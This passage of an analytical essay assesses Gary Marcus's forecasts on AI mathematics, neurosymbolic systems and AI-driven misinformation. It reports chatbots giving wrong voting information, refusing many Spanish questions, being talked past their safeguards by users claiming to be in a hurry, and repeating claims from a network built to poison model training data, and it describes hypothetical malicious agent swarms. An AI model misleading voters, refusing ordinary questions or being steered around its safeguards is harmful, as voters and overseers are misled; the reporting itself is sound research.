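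Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters on the site Metaculus were predicting about 2035 just before the announcement, and the 2040s as recently as July. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, but many people who didn't share Marcus's doubts were also surprised.

### How much the mathematician mattered

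Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued against reading too much into it. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it without Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who steered the work. He argued that AGI had not arrived, since it would not have needed the mathematician. He compared the moment to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, which he said led to little outside the game.

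Alpöge's account supports part of this. He had prepared for the problem since his student days, and he chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas he had seen work together in a simpler setting. But he also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and for a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested making the chain √X long. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians. Marcus wrote that, so far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, but Alpöge's letter describes at least one idea that he found new and shocking, even though he knows the field.

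Marcus also can't infer from Alpöge's help that AGI hasn't arrived. Under the definition he accepted in 2025, an AGI can do almost any cognitive task a human can. No human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in over 150 years of trying, so a system could meet that definition and still need help with it. His conclusion may well be correct, but the evidence for it has to come from the ordinary tasks that models still do badly.

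OpenAI's results from the previous month are better evidence on guidance. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reported that month that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which counted 377 results and contrasted them with Alpöge's long, expert-guided work with Claude. The model usually failed, with a success rate of around 9% even counting partial progress. But it made at least some progress on hundreds of research problems without a gifted mathematician guiding it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the human supplies the essential part.

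In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) had complained the next day that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its method or its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a legitimate step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality. The figure of 4,000 gives some of the missing information about failures. Whether the system used Lean is relevant to the other half of his case.

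### Whether a model with a tool is a hybrid

Marcus had told Klein that AI needed new approaches, and he had long favoured hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems. He now says the industry has built them. In July 2024 he pointed to two Google DeepMind programs for mathematics in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. A year later he published a post titled *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. In April 2026 he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. He also counts code interpreters, arguing that running code hands an important part of the work to symbolic AI. In a later post on X, he called all this "absolute vindication".

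When someone asks a model with a code interpreter for the product of two 20-digit numbers, the model writes a line of code that multiplies them. The software around the model runs the line and adds the result to the text the model is reading, and the model reports it. The answer is exact because ordinary arithmetic code produced it, and the model only had to turn the request into code. A coding agent repeats this cycle many times, editing files, running tests and using the error messages to decide what to change.

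If that counts as a hybrid, Marcus has a strong case, since tools of this kind are now widespread. But by that definition, his critics were recommending hybrids too. In his thread about the podcast, Labenz responded to the complaint that language models can't do arithmetic by suggesting that they write code for a computer to run. For physics, he suggested connecting them to a simulator and cited Google research in which this had been done. He presented this as a reason to be optimistic about language models, which Marcus wanted to look beyond.

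Since *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus had defended a more specific proposal, that a mind needs variables and rules as part of its own machinery. A calculator outside the network doesn't add these to the network, which remains the same kind of network as before. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, defines the field as integrating neural networks with symbolic reasoning, but people disagree about whether calling a separate program counts as integration. One reader of Marcus's newsletter agreed that conventional software around the model accounts for the recent gains in agents, but said Marcus's claim of victory was unearned because such software is not neurosymbolic AI.

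Some prominent researchers reject the more ambitious version. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, is known for the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that exploit growing computer power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way these networks learn. These objections don't apply to a model that merely runs code.

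The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, offers something close to a controlled comparison of hybrid systems and language models. In 2024 two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof was a hybrid in which a neural network proposed steps and the proof checker Lean accepted only valid ones, after people had translated the problems into Lean. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold with a language model that solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants. OpenAI said its model had used no tools. The companies did not publish their full training methods, and a proof checker may have helped in training. But at the contest itself, the design without formal proof did better than the previous year's hybrid.

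Claude Code is a harder case because the model and the software depend on each other. Without the software, the model could not run a test. But the software would be of little use with GPT-3, because a coding agent works only if other programs can use the model's output, step after step. Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would not do this reliably, and as late as November 2025 he wrote that models "still don't work reliably with external tools". Something in the models must have improved for Claude Code to become, five months later, the biggest advance since the language model itself. The claim that it "isn't better because of scaling" is therefore too strong, although this doesn't show that scale is all you need, since more training of several kinds probably contributed along with size. Measuring how much each part contributes would require running old and new models in the same software, and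 the new model with and without it.

Alpöge's letter suggests that he and Claude worked out the ideas for the Riemann proof largely in ordinary mathematical language and also wrote them up formally in Lean. He had not mastered the whole argument when he announced it, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so without a proof checker nobody could have been confident that it was right. About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October batch came with proof code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

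Marcus had asked for reliability all along, and in mathematics a symbolic program now provides much of it. He is also right that few other fields have anything comparable. Programmers can run tests, which catch many but not all mistakes. Marcus doubts that a library built for mathematics will be much use in biology, business or robotics.

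## Did cheap text flood public life with misinformation?

The forecast about misinformation that Marcus gave Klein is a chain of claims, and a break anywhere weakens everything after it:

1. Language models make fabricated stories nearly free.
2. The stories look authoritative.
3. There are too many of them for anyone to check.
4. Readers end up believing everything or nothing.
5. Websites and search engines suffer, because people no longer trust what they find there.

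### The price of a troll farm

Marcus supported the first claim by comparing costs. In Bownds's extracts, Marcus says that Russian trolls spent about $1 million a month during the 2016 election and could now buy their own version of GPT-3 for less than $500,000. Labenz traced the second figure to MosaicML, which advertised training a model of GPT-3's quality at that price. Marcus was therefore comparing a monthly running cost with the one-off cost of building a model. The buyer would still have to pay for computers to run it, and for the accounts, staff and advertising needed to put propaganda in front of people.

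Text had still become very cheap. Labenz put OpenAI's ordinary price at about a cent a page, so the 10,000 fake stories in Marcus's example would have cost around $100 at a page each. But the comparison doesn't show that a shortage of text had held the trolls back. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of what the Russian operation posted there in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, so the operation may not have failed entirely. Marcus is one of the paper's 22 authors.

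Later in 2023 Marcus hosted his own podcast. In one episode, Aventine's *How AI Will Turbocharge Misinformation*, he said that the cost of creating misinformation had "basically gone to zero". His guest Rumman Chowdhury, a former ethics director at Twitter, pointed out that much of misinformation is about what people want to believe, not only the quality of the information. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier developed that objection the same year in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that the internet already held far more misinformation than people consumed, and that the minority who consume a lot of it mostly go looking for it. On this view, demand and distribution limit how much misinformation people consume, so extra supply changes little.

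An example from Marcus's own episode fits their argument rather well. In May 2023, a fake picture of the Pentagon on fire briefly pushed down the stock market. It was a single image, and it spread because verified Twitter accounts shared it.

### Counting the sites

The best-known measure of volume comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In April 2023, its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce and found 49 sites written mostly or entirely by AI, according to *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, counted 3,006 sites in 16 languages by 17 March 2026. By early September, the total was 3,749. The Decoder had reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month in March, but the September total implies closer to 130 a month.

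NewsGuard lists a site only if it publishes a substantial amount of AI content with little human oversight, looks like ordinary journalism to an average reader, and doesn't clearly disclose the AI. NewsGuard surely misses many such sites. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone, though the definitions may differ.

These numbers show that machine-written news has multiplied, but they are weaker evidence that misinformation has. NewsGuard now uses better detection software than it had in 2023, which accounts for some of the rise. Many of the sites exist to earn advertising money, and a machine-written article can be true. A count of sites also doesn't show how many people read them. People clearly do read some of them. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes owners who say they get 50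 million page views a month. The owners had bought legitimate news sites with established names and filled them with AI content, which suggests that an audience was harder to get than text.

Labenz had hoped that detectors would help. He linked to one that "seems to work more often than not". He also mentioned OpenAI's plan to hide a signal in its models' text, but doubted the signal would survive people trying to get around it. OpenAI released its own detector that January. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it after six months for low accuracy.

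Text detection has since improved enough for NewsGuard (2026) to launch a live feed of AI content farms, combining software from Pangram Labs with human analysts. A whole website gives a detector far more text to analyze than a single post does. Image detection has a worse record. NewsGuard found that leading tools often labeled authentic pictures as fake, which gives people a reason to dismiss real evidence. Even a perfect detector could only show whether a machine wrote something, not whether it is true.

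### Propaganda at election time

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would often have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

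This is good evidence that AI deepfakes did not transform those elections, but it is weaker evidence against Marcus's claim, which was mainly about text. A collection of known fakes will tend to include striking videos and audio clips and miss dull text that nobody suspected.

In the 2026 US midterms, the clearest new problem involved small amounts of text. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that ChatGPT was using sites of unknown origin in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) recounts that one of these sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first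 and linked to the Beacon. ChatGPT cited the Beacon or a related site in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a broader audit by NewsGuard. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled local news. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

One person could write 16 stories without any AI. The Beacon didn't need a large volume of text, because a chatbot relayed its message to people who had never heard of it. This complicates the argument from Simon and his colleagues, because chatbots are now a means of distribution, and a propagandist can reach their users by getting a chatbot to cite a page.

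Careless machine text can get into chatbots' answers in the same way. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, Washington Post, 2026) tested six chatbots on addresses in every US county. It found frequent errors across more than 3,000 guides, including a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist. Often the chatbot had cited a website that contained wrong information and appeared to be partly AI-made. Of everything measured in 2026, this comes closest to the damage to search that Marcus predicted.

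It is harder to establish how many people ask chatbots to produce election propaganda. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election-integrity rules made up about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. That is reassuring about Claude, but a serious propagandist would probably choose a model whose owner doesn't monitor its use.

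### Wrong answers without a propagandist

Most of the wrong answers voters got from chatbots probably had no propagandist behind them. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Its researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives these results:

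| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Voting-logistics answers in October with a wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Voting-logistics answers in October that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline | 5.9% |
| Claude's voting answers that were wrong or outdated | about 1 in 3 |
| Copilot's | about 1 in 4 |
| ChatGPT's | about 1 in 10 |
| Spanish voting questions that got a refusal, an error or no answer | 32% |
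| The same questions in English | 14% |

In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported a higher failure rate in September, nearly a third, from a study that also counted incomplete answers.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' responses. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers ran part of the test through an API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. In a separate experiment, NPR got four of five chatbots to list candidates, mostly by saying that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI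 objected that this was unrepresentative of how most voters use ChatGPT. Meta pointed to more than $30 billion of spending on safety and security over a decade. SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not respond.

These errors support Marcus's complaint about reliability more than his forecast of a propaganda flood. It is also hard to tell how much harm such errors cause, because the researchers did not follow any voters to see who missed a deadline, and the published results don't include a comparison with what the same people would have found through an ordinary search. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude suggests that much of the problem is fixable.

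### Persuasion in both directions

The evidence on a separate question, whether false text changes minds, has moved in Marcus's favour. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better prompts up to 27%, while size and personal tailoring mattered less. The methods worked by getting models to present a lot of information quickly, and where they made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

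A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared against debaters who had since had extra coaching.

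So a mass of fact-like text does persuade people, in large part because of its quantity. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation. Many people will never see a given fabricated article, and those who do can stop reading after one line.

The same power is relevant to Klein's worry that bullshit had become easier to produce while truth had not. Labenz answered that expertise and advice would become nearly free too, so that someone without a doctor could consult a medical model. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this directly in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against their particular reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few human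 experts would have the time or patience to do this for thousands of strangers. In a follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

Costello and others reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory about as much when it argued for the theory as it lowered belief when it argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, which gives the truth some advantage if whoever runs the model chooses to require accuracy.

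Klein was therefore wrong that only bullshit would get cheaper to produce. But correction, like propaganda, has trouble reaching people, because the believer has to join the conversation.

### Swarms

The 2026 *Science* paper on AI swarms contains a stronger version of the 2023 warning. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human oversight. Such agents could join online communities and agree with one another, making it seem that most people hold some view. Since people tend to adjust their opinions to those of their peers, this might persuade them where many fake articles would not.

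This argument answers the objection about distribution better than the one based on GPT-3's price, because the agents distribute the text themselves. But it is still mostly a forecast. The paper describes its routes to harm as "conditional claims that may materialize", and mentions trends that could limit them, such as growing scepticism towards unverified content and a return to accountable journalism. If those trends continue, readers will become more selective rather than believing everything or nothing.

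There is already some evidence for one danger described in the paper. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will absorb them. In a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, a post of 24 October, Marcus (2026) listed "wholesale disinformation" among the technology's harms, along with phishing and deepfake pornography. He wrote that it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had been a net detriment to society, but gave no figures for the disinformation. There is good evidence that fabricated text costs almost nothing to produce, that machine-written sites have multiplied, and that unreliable pages are getting into chatbots' answers. There is much less evidence that readers lose the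 ability or the will to tell true from false, and the danger to society depends on that step. In a survey that Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, which they would have little reason to do if they had decided to believe nothing.
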